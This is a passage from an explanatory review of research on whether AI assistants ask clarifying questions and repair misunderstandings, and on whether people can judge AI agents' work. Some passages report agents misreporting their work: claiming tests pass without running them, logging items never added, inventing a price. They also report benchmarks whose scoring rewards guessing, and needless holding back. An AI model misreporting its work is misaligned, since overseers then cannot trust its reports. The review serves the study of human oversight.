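In all of these experiments, the pair finished its work in one sitting, and the model usually had the whole conversation available. In everyday use, somebody may return to an assistant after a week, and the assistant may have only a compressed record of what they agreed. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examines whether an agreement survives when an agent condenses it into memory, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it.

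## Do AI systems notice and repair misunderstandings?

AI systems often carry on when a request is unclear, leaving the person to find and correct the misunderstanding. Models usually change their work once someone points out a mistake, although parts of the old version can come back later. Most tests cover only part of this process, but a model may judge that it should check with the user and then not do so, or ask a good question and then use the answer poorly.

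### Who does the repairing in real chats?

Researchers can measure how hard partners work at understanding each other by sorting the turns of a conversation into grounding acts, such as acknowledgements, clarifying questions and repairs. David Traum and James Allen proposed a scheme of this kind in 1992. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, adapted the idea to chats with language models and put the acts into three groups:

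| Group | Act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing (the speaker seems to have understood) | Next turn | The assistant answers the question |
| | Acknowledgement | "I see", or repeating the request |
| | Follow-up | "Can you make it longer?" |
| Disambiguating (the speaker may be unsure) | Clarification | "Do you want a story, or a plan for one?" |
| | Overresponse | The assistant gives both the plan and the story |
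| Addressing (something has gone wrong) | Repair | "I meant JavaScript, not Python" |
| | Reformulation | The user makes the same request in other words |
| | Restart | The user leaves and begins again with the same request |

Overresponses count as disambiguating acts because an assistant that is unsure what the user wants can answer several possible requests at once instead of asking.

Shaikh and colleagues applied this scheme to three sets of conversations. WildChat contains the public's chats with several OpenAI models, and the Bing Chat logs come from a commercial assistant that also ran on OpenAI models. In MultiWOZ, both sides are people, one of whom plays the assistant in tasks such as booking a hotel. GPT-4o-mini labelled the turns, and the researchers checked its labels against 108 messages they had labelled by hand.

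| | Chats with a model | Chats with a person playing the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Users' turns that repair | 18% | 3% |
| Users' turns that reformulate | 5% | 4% |
| Users' turns that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| Assistants' turns that clarify | 2% | 2% |
| Assistants' turns that overrespond | 45% | 5% |
| Users' follow-ups for each one by the assistant | 15.6 | 1.7 |

Shaikh and colleagues conclude that people clarify three times as often as models and follow up about sixteen times as often. But both figures compare users with assistants in the same chats, and users and assistants have different jobs. The people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ clarified in only 2% of their turns, so the low rate for models doesn't show that a person in their place would have clarified more often. The hand-labelled sample also contained only seven clarifications, too few to tell how well GPT-4o-mini recognises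 them.

The difference in repairs is better evidence of a problem. Users corrected a model in 18% of their turns but a human assistant in 3%. Some of this difference may be due to the tasks, since a hotel booking involves a few standard details, while a WildChat user can ask for anything. Many users also gave up on a chat and tried again. People who used WildChat more than once began 10.7% of their sessions by repairing or rewording a request from the previous half hour.

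Failures also tended to come in runs. In WildChat, 12% of users' first turns signalled a failure, but once a user had signalled one, the chance that their next turn would too was 30%. The figures for Bing Chat were 8% and 32%. Early failures may cause later ones, but a request that is hard to explain, or that the model can't carry out, would produce the same pattern. Only an experiment that fixed some early failures and left others alone could separate these explanations.

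### The RIFTS benchmark

Shaikh and colleagues used the WildChat logs to build RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 real requests that tests whether a model asks a question when one is needed. They had to decide which requests need a question, and they did this by predicting what the user would do next:

1. They trained a forecaster, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, on chats in which a marker after each user message showed what kind of act the user's next message would contain. The forecaster learned to predict this from the user's message alone, without seeing the assistant's reply.
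2. They kept opening requests for which the forecaster was right, then took those it was most confident about. These fall into four roughly equal categories: the user goes on to advance, to disambiguate, to address a failure, or to do none of these.
3. They removed unsuitable requests, such as those for explicit content.
4. They gave each remaining request to the model under test and had GPT-4o-mini label its reply. The model scores a point for a follow-up question in the advancing category, for a clarifying question in the disambiguating and addressing categories, and for neither in the last category.

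The idea is that some requests leave out so much that the user will have trouble whatever the model replies. One example is "Write me a resume", since the model has no information about the person's career. Other cases are more debatable. RIFTS treats a clarifying question as the right response to "What causes tailbone pain?", but many users would be happy with a list of common causes.

On a test set of 578 requests, seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 23% on average, and the best scored 27%. They correctly asked nothing in 96% of the cases that needed no question, but asked the right kind of question in only about 2% of the others. A model that never asked anything would score 24%, about the same as the seven models' average, because 139 of the requests need no question.

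Shaikh and colleagues also used the forecaster to decide when a model should ask questions. When it predicted trouble, they added an instruction to clarify or follow up, which raised Llama 3.1 8B's score to 54%. However, 291 of the 578 requests call for a clarifying question, so a model that always asked one would score 50%. Most of the improvement could therefore come from asking more often rather than at the right times. Forecasting was also easier here than it would be in ordinary use, because RIFTS consists of requests that were easy to classify for another forecaster of the same kind. On unselected messages, the forecaster scored 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

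All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025. Tests from 2026 use different tasks, so they can't show whether RIFTS scores have risen. But they include newer models and measure some of the skills that RIFTS combines or leaves out.

### Noticing that something is unclear

Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant to send "the budget" to a client, and the folder contains two budgets. The assistant first has to notice that the request could mean either file. It then has to ask which one the manager wants, rather than something else, such as when to send it. Next it has to send the file the manager names, and if the client asks for another copy a week later, it has to remember which file that was. A test that checked only whether the client got the right file couldn't show which step a failing assistant got wrong, and it would pass an assistant that guessed correctly. RIFTS covers at most the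 first two steps, because it ends with the model's first reply, so the model never gets an answer to any question it asks.

*Seeing Is Not Sharing* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2026) tested the first skill with recordings of one person guiding another along a route, using slightly different maps. For example, the guide's map shows two parked vans and the follower's shows only one, so both can talk about "the parked van" without realising that they mean different vans. The researchers gave vision-language models the transcript, with or without the maps, and asked whether the two people had the same landmark in mind for each of 13,077 phrases. They did for 72% of the phrases.

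With only the dialogue, the main model, Qwen3-VL-8B, recognised 59% of the matches and 68% of the cases without a match. With both maps, it recognised 82% of the matches but only 52% of the other cases. Overall accuracy rose from 61% to 74%, just two percentage points above the 72% it would have achieved by answering "yes" every time. With only the follower's map, the model caught just a quarter of the 239 outright misunderstandings.

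Written descriptions of the maps had nearly the same effect as the pictures, while the model answered "no" far more often when the images were blank. Li and colleagues conclude that the model treated a landmark's presence on both maps as evidence that the two people had already agreed about it. A person makes the same mistake by assuming that a colleague knows about a file because it is in a shared folder.

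Not every model made this mistake. Seeing the maps made one of the other four models less likely to say "yes", and another mostly said "no" with or without the maps. All five are small open models, with at most 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. The models also judged other people's conversation without taking part in it. People understand less when they overhear a conversation than when they are in it, because they can't ask questions. The results may therefore underestimate how well these models would notice misunderstandings in their own conversations.

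With more than two partners, there are more beliefs to keep track of. In *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* (Zhu, Bradford and colleagues, 2026), three directors each see one side of a Lego structure, without knowing which side, and must combine what they see to tell a builder how to make it. The researchers recorded ten groups of people and annotated their speech, gestures and moves. They gave this record to language models and asked what the group had built so far or what its members jointly believed.

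The answers were scored with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of items two lists share, divided by the total length of both lists. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists. Given the speech, gestures and moves of nine groups, Qwen3-4B scored 0.67 for its descriptions of the final structure. GPT-5-mini, with GPT-5 filling in the answers it left out, scored only 0.25. A set of simple logical rules scored 0.37.

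Qwen3-4B is small enough to run on a laptop and seems unlikely to understand the groups so much better than OpenAI's models, so the result may have more to do with how each model handled the format. The test of shared beliefs has a different weakness. Its answer key comes from applying the logical rules to human annotations, and one rule is that saying something shows that the speaker believes it. Applied to the flight simulator, this rule would wrongly record that the first officer was having no trouble with the aircraft.

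Elizabeth, Lecorvé and colleagues point out another limit in *Conversational Grounding in LLMs*, a conference poster from August 2026. Tests of this kind score beliefs over the course of one recorded conversation, so they don't show whether a system could recover from its own mistakes. Testing that requires the system to take part in the conversation.

### Asking the right question

A model that can recognise when it should check with someone may still not do so. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, short scenarios in which an agent is about to take an action such as deleting a file. The models chose between going ahead, asking for permission, asking for a missing fact and refusing. They then carried out 48 of the tasks themselves with simulated tools. Every model stopped to ask less often when doing the task than when judging the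 proposed action, and for one model the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

In the second version, the models did not see the proposed action, so they could choose a safer one that needed no permission. This may explain part of the fall. Even so, a test that only asks a model whether it should check with the user will probably overestimate how often it actually checks.

Asking for permission is different from repairing a misunderstanding. It can be sensible for a model to ask "May I permanently delete this file?" even when the user's meaning is clear, whereas it would ask "Which of the two reports do you mean?" because the meaning is unclear. Many tests count both kinds of question together, which makes it hard to tell which one a model is bad at.

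Some widely used benchmarks don't reward models for asking for missing information. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) examines the multi-turn part of BFCL, a leaderboard for how well models use software tools. Half of the tasks in that part have a turn in which something is missing, such as the name of the stock the user wants to buy. The model should ask for it, according to the benchmark's own definition, but the scoring program skips that turn, so guessing there isn't penalized. If the model asks again on a later turn where the program expects an action, it fails the task, because the simulated user follows a fixed script and never answers questions.

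Each of these tasks has a twin in which nothing is missing. Liu and Han used 223 such pairs to score the decision itself:

decision accuracy = ½ × (share of complete requests on which the model acts + share of incomplete requests on which it holds back)

A model "acts" when it tries to change something, for example by placing an order. A model that always acts gets 100% on the complete requests and 0% on the incomplete ones, for a score of 50%, and a model that never acts also scores 50%. GPT-5.4 acted on 83% of the complete requests and did not act on 78% of the incomplete ones, for a score of 81%, the highest of seven models. The next four were two to four points behind. On the same incomplete tasks, the official scoring ranked GPT-5.4 sixth.

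When Liu and Han added a line telling GPT-5.4 not to ask questions, its official scores rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points on three groups of tasks, with no detectable change in decision accuracy. Tuning a model for this leaderboard could make it guess more. A high score on Liu and Han's own measure doesn't show that a model asked a useful question, because the model can also hold back by refusing or by looking something up.

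Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, come closer to testing whether AI systems notice and repair misunderstandings. They withheld three to five pieces of information from each of 300 programming and database tasks. In one database task, the user wants a count of "quick pit stops" but never says how quick. The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions. The colleague supplies the missing information if the question is about one of the gaps and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

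The score, called Ask-F1, combines recall (the share of gaps the agent asked about) and precision (the share of its questions that were relevant):

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. The results for the database tasks were:

| Model | Gaps found | Relevant questions | Ask-F1 | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask |
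|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 55% | 22% | 86% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% | 32% | 86% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 45% | 89% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 58% | 91% | 39% |

The two OpenAI models asked about few of the gaps, while Gemini found more but asked many irrelevant questions. On the programming tasks, no model found more than 36% of the gaps or solved more than 10% of the tasks.

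The drop in solved tasks makes the models look worse than the other columns do, because an agent has to find every gap to solve a task. An agent with a 60% chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four only 13% of the time. Recall is a fairer measure, but it is still low. *iPrefBench* (2026) reports a similar figure for agents that operate a phone. The best one asked for only 44% of the details that nobody but the user could have known.

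HiL-Bench also shows why an agent can't always ask everything at the start. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the request but not look at the database, it found 11% of the gaps instead of 61%. An agent that hasn't seen the data has no reason to ask which of two columns the user means. RIFTS scores a model on its reply to the opening message, so it would miss most gaps of this kind.

### Using the answer and keeping it

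An agent in HiL-Bench gets a clear answer when it asks a good question. A real person may answer by correcting something the model has already done, and the model then has to find everything that depended on the mistake. As with people, the model's later work is better evidence of repair than its acknowledgement of the correction. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) compares the two. In coding tasks, models acknowledged 93.5% of corrections but revised their work in only 86.4% of cases. In writing tasks, they acknowledged 84.0% and revised their work in 94.3% of cases.

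Models have more trouble repairing a misunderstanding when the user signals a problem without giving the right answer. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) reports that the GPT and Phi models it tested kept their original wrong answer more than 70% of the time after such a signal. The signal also led all the tested models to make more mistakes when they had correctly recognised that a question had no answer. A good partner has to treat the signal as a reason to check its answer, and a test should include cases in which the model's original answer was right.

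A plan the user has dropped can still appear in a model's answer. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) examines tasks that ten models got right in a plain version but wrong when the conversation included a change. When the user rejected a proposal and kept the original requirement, the rejected proposal appeared in 60% of the new wrong answers. When the user replaced the original requirement, the old one appeared in 31%. These are shares of the errors, not of all answers, so they don't show how often the problem occurs. They also include answers where the old value appeared in an explanation or code comment, which a model may mention without using.

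Keeping a correction over a longer period takes some form of memory. *Frame of Reference* (Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can store what two people have established and refer back to it. Its benchmark, IndiRef, has 400 questions about recorded conversations, such as what colour the sofa was "in the second house that I visited". The conversation mentions several sofas, so a model has to connect the sofa to a house, the house to an order of events, and the word "I" to the right speaker.

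People answered 87.5% of the questions correctly in a check of the benchmark. With the whole conversation available, the best model in any category, Gemma 2 27B, got 56%, as judged by another language model. The models did especially badly on questions about things that one speaker had only implied. For example, if somebody asks whether your bathroom has a pink towel, you can infer that they have seen a bathroom with one, and may later call it "the bathroom with the pink towel that you had seen". In one of the two sets of conversations, this kind of inference was by far the most common way people built common ground, but no model answered more than 40% of these questions correctly.

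Mohapatra and colleagues then replaced the full conversation with kinds of memory an assistant might use when a conversation gets too long. Using the same set of conversations, they asked Llama 3.1 8B where things were. It scored 38% with the full text, 34% with a structured record of objects and their relations, 26% with a summary, and at most 16% when it searched for relevant passages instead. A summary may mention the sofa and the house but leave out how they are related.

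IndiRef tested only models with at most 32 billion parameters, all from 2024 or early 2025, and it measures memory in general rather than memory for corrections. In a more direct test, a user would correct a mistake early on, the assistant would condense the conversation, and it would then get a task where it could easily repeat the mistake. GPT-4.1 needed the same instruction to rotate a piece in two successive puzzles, which was a much easier test because it still had the whole conversation.

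### When is a question worth asking?

A model that asked about everything would miss few misunderstandings, but nobody would want to use it. Whether a question is worthwhile depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the chance of misreading the request without asking, *q* the chance that remains after asking, *L* the cost of a misreading, and *c* the cost of the question. Without a question, the expected cost is *p* × *L*. With one, it is *c* + *q* × *L*. Asking pays when

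(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *c*

Suppose a misreading leads to 4 hours of rework, and asking a question takes 0.1 hour (six minutes) and cuts the chance of misreading from 20% to 5%. The expected time spent on asking and rework is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 hour without the question and 0.1 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.3 hour with it, so asking saves half an hour on average.

If the initial chance of misreading is 2%, going ahead without asking loses an average of 0.02 × 4 = 0.08 hour. Asking takes 0.1 hour, so it takes more time than it saves even if it removes all doubt. If a question always removes three quarters of the risk, as in the first case, asking saves time on average when the initial risk is above about 3.3%.

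By the same calculation, a second question that cuts the risk from 5% to 1.25% is still worth asking, because it saves 0.15 hour of expected rework for 0.1 hour of effort. A third would save less than 0.04 hour, which is less than the time it takes to ask.

Whether an agent should ask a question also depends on when the user will see it. An agent that stops at midnight to ask may wait until morning for an answer. If the delay matters, it may do better to guess and state its assumption, or to work on another part of the task. When the answer is short, covering both readings can be even more efficient. This is a point in favour of some of the overresponses in the chat logs, although they give the user more to read.

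Several benchmarks now penalise needless questions. Trinh and colleagues present Ask-F1 as the first measure to do so, but *iPrefBench* credits an earlier benchmark, Ask-before-Plan (2024). *LHAW* (2026), which removes information from long tasks, flags questions that repeat earlier ones, are already answered in the instructions, or bring too little improvement for the number asked. In DelegationBench, models held back in 19% to 29% of cases where most human annotators would have gone ahead.

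These measures don't usually account for the stakes. Decision accuracy on the BFCL pairs gives equal weight to acting too soon and to holding back needlessly. In the example above, failing to ask at a 20% risk wastes 0.5 hour on average, more than twelve times the 0.04 hour wasted by asking at a 2% risk, if the question again removes three quarters of the risk. For a task that takes two minutes to redo, the needless question would be the worse mistake. Ask-F1 has the same limitation, because an irrelevant question lowers it by the same amount for either task.

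Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, come closest to the calculation. In their benchmark, the user's request has several possible meanings, and a simulated user answers the model's questions. The reward for a conversation is

reward = 1 if the model settles on the right meaning (otherwise 0) − cost of its messages − penalties

The penalties cover things like redundant questions and questions that don't help separate the possible meanings. Models with similar success rates could get very different rewards. DeepSeek V4 Flash found the right meaning 73% of the time and had an average reward of 0.61, while K2-Think V2 found it 74% of the time but averaged −4.24.

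K2-Think V2 asked more questions, but nearly all of the difference comes from the length of its messages. Ta and colleagues penalize the text the assistant produces but not the user's time, so the reward doesn't measure the *c* in the formula above. When the simulated user gave contradictory answers instead of cooperative ones, Qwen 3.5 Flash's reward fell from 0.57 to 0.40, and its conversations more than doubled in length. A test with only cooperative users therefore understates the downside of asking questions.

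More questions don't necessarily lead to better work either. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents carry out computer tasks for different kinds of user. When GPT-6 Astra could choose whether to ask questions, it asked at least one in 38% of the cases with such a user. When the researchers forced it to ask every time, its average task score changed from 0.43 to 0.42, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and it needed 38 steps per task instead of 28. This suggests that a general instruction to ask more is a poor remedy. Well-chosen questions could still help, since the extra questions probably included many that the agent had good reason not to ask.

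### People repair less when they think they are talking to a machine

Users don't always correct misunderstandings they notice. Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie (2016), in *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, had people talk to a chatbot whose replies either appeared on a screen or came from a person who spoke them aloud. Some participants knew that a chatbot was producing the words. People tried to repair fewer misunderstandings when they read the replies on a screen, and also when they knew the words came from a chatbot.

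This finding may be compatible with the chat logs, even though users there repaired six times as often with a model as with a human assistant. The number of repairs depends on both how many misunderstandings arise and what share of them users correct. Users of WildChat and Bing Chat may have met so many more misunderstandings that they made more repairs even while correcting a smaller share. Correcting a chatbot in 2016 also achieved little. People who have seen a current model fix its work may be more willing to correct it, which could be tested by repeating the experiment.

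If people still hold back, a model has to detect more misunderstandings itself, because it will get fewer hints than a human partner would. Holding back also affects RIFTS, which uses what users did next to decide which requests needed a clarifying question. A user who changes the subject or leaves may be satisfied or may have given up, and RIFTS counts both as cases where no question was needed.

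## Can people tell what an AI agent is trying to do?

People often misjudge an AI agent's work, even when they can read its plan and a full record of what it did. Better displays help people check the work faster and feel more confident, but small experiments have not clearly shown that they make people more accurate. An agent's own account can also leave out most of its work or describe steps it never took. Roboticists measure how early a machine's behaviour reveals its goal, and part of their method also applies to software.

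### Legibility and predictability

Suppose a robot is reaching for one of two cups that stand close together. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, call its movement predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer the goal quickly and confidently.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, use making coffee to illustrate the difference between legible and predictable actions. A legible action makes it easy to infer the person's goal, as when you see someone pour beans into a grinder and infer that they want coffee. A predictable action is what you expect when you already know the goal, so if you know that someone wants coffee, you expect them to pour beans into a grinder.

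An action can reveal its goal and also match what an observer who knows the goal would expect, but it may not do both when several goals would explain it. A hand that moves straight towards the right-hand cup does what that observer would expect, but for much of the way it could be heading for either cup. If it swings out to the right, the goal is clear sooner, but an observer who knew the goal would not have expected the detour. Alice made a similar trade-off in the convoy when she passed up a shorter route because Bob would have found it harder to follow.

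To put numbers on this, Dragan and Srinivasa assume that observers expect a robot to move efficiently. Each path has a cost, such as its length, and the cheapest path is the most predictable:

predictability = exp(−cost of the path)

An observer who doesn't know the goal can use the same costs to reason backwards. For each possible goal, they consider how much of a detour the robot would be making if it were going there. If the goals seemed equally likely at the start, the probability of each is roughly proportional to

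exp(−(cost so far + cheapest way to finish − cheapest route from the start))

Suppose the robot has moved a little way, and its path would be 0.1 units longer than necessary if it is going to the right-hand cup and 0.6 units longer if it is going to the left-hand one. These detours give exp(−0.1) = 0.90 and exp(−0.6) = 0.55, so the observer should put the probability that the right-hand cup is the goal at 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.55) = 0.62.

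The legibility score averages the observer's probability for the true goal over the whole movement, with more weight on early moments:

legibility = sum of (weight × probability of the true goal) ÷ sum of the weights

Early moments count for more because an observer who learns the goal only as the hand closes around the cup has no time to use the information. Here is an invented example with three moments:

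| Moment | Weight | Direct path | Exaggerated path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Middle | 2 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| Late | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| **Legibility** | | **0.60** | **0.79** |

The direct path scores (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.9) ÷ 6 = 0.60. The exaggerated path scores (3 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.85 + 1 × 0.95) ÷ 6 = 0.79. The exaggerated path is more legible, but it is less predictable because it is longer.

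Experiments with a simulated dot, a two-armed robot and a person confirmed that the two properties can conflict in practice. Dragan and Srinivasa also tested how far a robot should exaggerate. They made seven paths for a dot heading towards one of two goals, starting with the most direct and allowing each later path to be less direct. Each participant watched a 28-second video of one path and stopped it when they felt sure of the goal. A wrong answer scored zero, and a right answer scored more the earlier it came.

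Across 297 usable responses, moderately exaggerated paths were significantly more legible than the direct one. Exaggerating beyond a certain point brought no further benefit, though the average score did not fall significantly even for the most extreme path. People who watched that path either guessed at the beginning or waited until the end, which suggested that the middle was confusing.

A follow-up with 90 people therefore showed everyone the first half of the movement and then asked for a prediction. People were more confident and more often right with the moderate path than with the direct or the most exaggerated one. With the most exaggerated path, they were also more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither goal. The formula can't represent this doubt, because it divides all the probability among the goals on its list.

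### From robot arms to software agents

A software agent reveals its goal through plans, progress reports, questions and visible reasoning, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. In 2004, Klein and colleagues listed revealing status and intentions as one of ten challenges for automation.

A tester could apply the legibility score by stopping the record of an agent's work at several points and asking readers to divide 100 points among its possible goals. Suppose a manager asks an agent to "clean up the customer list", which could mean merging duplicate entries or removing customers who no longer buy anything. The agent opens the file and sorts it by name. Sorting is a sensible start for either job, so readers might give 50 points to each. If the agent had first written "I'll merge the duplicates", readers would have known its goal from the start.

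A robot has to take a less direct path to be legible, whereas this agent only has to write a sentence. Legibility and predictability should therefore conflict less in software, although the reader has to spend time on the extra text. But the agent's sentence is separate from its work, so the two may not match. An agent can write that it will merge duplicates and then delete them, whereas a robot that swings its hand to the right is getting closer to the right-hand cup.

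Choosing which goals to offer as possible answers is also harder with an AI agent. The robot's observers picked between two goals they could see, but someone who delegates a task has usually set the goal and needs to know how the agent has interpreted it. Interpretations are hard to list in advance, so a test should let readers answer "none of these", as the robot follow-up in effect did.

Whether early legibility matters depends on when people check on the agent. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they oversee agents in four ways: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. A developer who is watching can use an early signal to prevent wasted work, while one who returns at the end mainly needs an accurate record of what the agent did.

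*When to Intervene?* (2026) provides a dataset, ReInBench, that can be used to test the timing of interventions. It contains 1,259 records of agents browsing the web, editing documents and working across applications. For 1,403 errors, it marks when the error began, when an observer could have recognised it, and whether the agent recovered by itself. A long delay between the start of an error and its first visible sign is a failure of legibility, because even a careful observer could not have noticed the error sooner. Recovery also matters because someone who stepped in at every error would interrupt agents that were about to correct themselves.

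A tester can also plant errors in a plan, and so know exactly what a careful reader should notice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) does this with AI-written plans for writing tasks. The errors are steps that are missing, unnecessary, wrong or out of order.

### Can people find the errors in an agent's record?

Several recent experiments test how well people judge an agent's finished work, which is easier to score than a guess about its goals. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that operates a web browser. The interface shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

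One task in the first study was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a youth price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three of the participants noticed. The interface described every step, but a reader had to spot one guess in a long, repetitive record.

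The researchers then compared three shorter summaries. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps, a cited text linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people correctly judged it 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the specification. People also took longest with the specification, at about 525 seconds per task compared with 390 for each of the others. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

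People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. They could see what the agent was trying to do but not whether it had done it. For example, a flowchart that shows "find the youth price" makes the goal clear but doesn't show that the agent made up the number.

For the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the full record and compared this display with the ordinary one. *HANSEL* (2026) describes a similar comparison, in which 14 people checked answers from web agents. Its new interface picked out the pages the agent had relied on, reopened them as live web pages and highlighted the relevant parts. In one task, the agent had searched for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit, and the highlighting showed the location it had used. Half of the answers in each study were wrong.

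| | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | *HANSEL* |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary display | 73% | 75% |
| Accuracy, new display | 77% | 82% |
| Average time, ordinary display | 233 seconds | 168 seconds |
| Average time, new display | 221 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Confidence out of 7, ordinary display | 4.17 | 4.82 |
| Confidence out of 7, new display | 4.60 | 6.05 |

The times for the web agents cover only the answers that people judged correctly. In both studies, the gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. For the web agents, 46 of 56 judgements were correct, compared with 42. With so few people, the studies could easily have missed a real improvement from better displays.

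The rise in confidence is more worrying. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 3.64 with the ordinary display and 4.82 with the new one. The new display's design may have contributed to this, because the researchers wrote its annotations by hand from the agent's own record. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the display marked that requirement with a green tick, which looks like the result of an independent check.

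### Knowing when to look more closely

People who read everything an agent produces save little time by using one, so they need some sign of when to look more closely. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can tell when to do so without such a sign. Thirty-six people each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained a defect that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, the code contained a defect but passed the checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions.

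Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the defects they missed. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they found the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. They seem to have had a better sense of how thoroughly they had checked than of whether the code was right.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Repairing a defect takes time, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have been enough to find the missed ones. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Researchers testing legibility therefore have to describe the observers as well as the agent, because the same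 code may be clear to some readers and not others.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

People face added time pressure when they must decide whether to step in while an agent is still working. Eight participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) described switching between an agent's written plan and a live view of its actions, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. People can't read both displays at once, even if each is clear. As one remedy, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that the agent finish a logical unit of work and then present all the changes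 together.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's success at intervening to the same degree once a problematic action was visible. Interviews suggested that people also needed to recognise when their judgement was needed. An observer can learn from a plan what the agent intends to do but may still not know which step is risky.

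### Does the account match the work?

A reader can understand an agent's account perfectly and still be wrong about what the agent did. In the first Magentic-UI study, one participant was ordering a pizza with some extras. The agent logged that it had added three items to the basket, and the participant believed this, but the basket contained only two. The log was legible by the robot definition because it made the goal clear, even though it was false.

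Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, looked for such mismatches in 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. They compared the agent's plan, its final report, and the log of its actions, which the surrounding software records automatically.

An average report mentioned only 9.4% of the agent's actions. This is partly unavoidable, since a report has to be shorter than the log, and a typical session had 59 actions while a typical report made four claims. It matters more whether those claims are the right ones. Many were about outcomes, such as "All tests pass", and in that example the agent had searched the test files but never run the tests. The researchers also hand-checked 99 claims, sampled from those that simple rules had failed to match to the log, and found no supporting action for 63. Because of how the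 claims were sampled, this isn't an error rate for reports in general.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured whether a report sticks to a plan that the agent has abandoned. They sorted every step into broad types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and calculated

drift = share of the report's steps that match the plan in order − share that match the log in order

They call this the repair index, though it has nothing to do with repairing misunderstandings. For example, an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file, edits it twice and stops, but reports all three planned steps. The whole report matches the plan, but only two thirds of it matches the log, so the drift is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33.

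The median drift was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But drift rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. Some of that correlation comes from how drift is calculated. If an agent carried out every planned step in order, anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log, so drift can't be above zero. The sessions in which agents departed furthest from their plans are better evidence, because the formula can score those reports as closer to either the plan or the log. Most of them were closer to the plan.

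Agents abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps, and developers were no more likely to change the code afterwards when the agent had strayed further from its plan. Leaving the plan was therefore not in itself a sign of trouble, and someone who stepped in at every departure would probably step in too often. Departures matter to a reader mainly because they make the report a less reliable description of what happened.

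These results concern final reports. Visible reasoning appeared in only 11.5% of the sessions, usually as a short summary, so the study can't show how faithful that reasoning is. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite two 2023 experiments, by Turpin and colleagues and by Lanham and colleagues, which found that a model's stated reasoning can differ from the process that produced its answer. A tester can look for this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the hint changes the model's answer but goes unmentioned in its reasoning.

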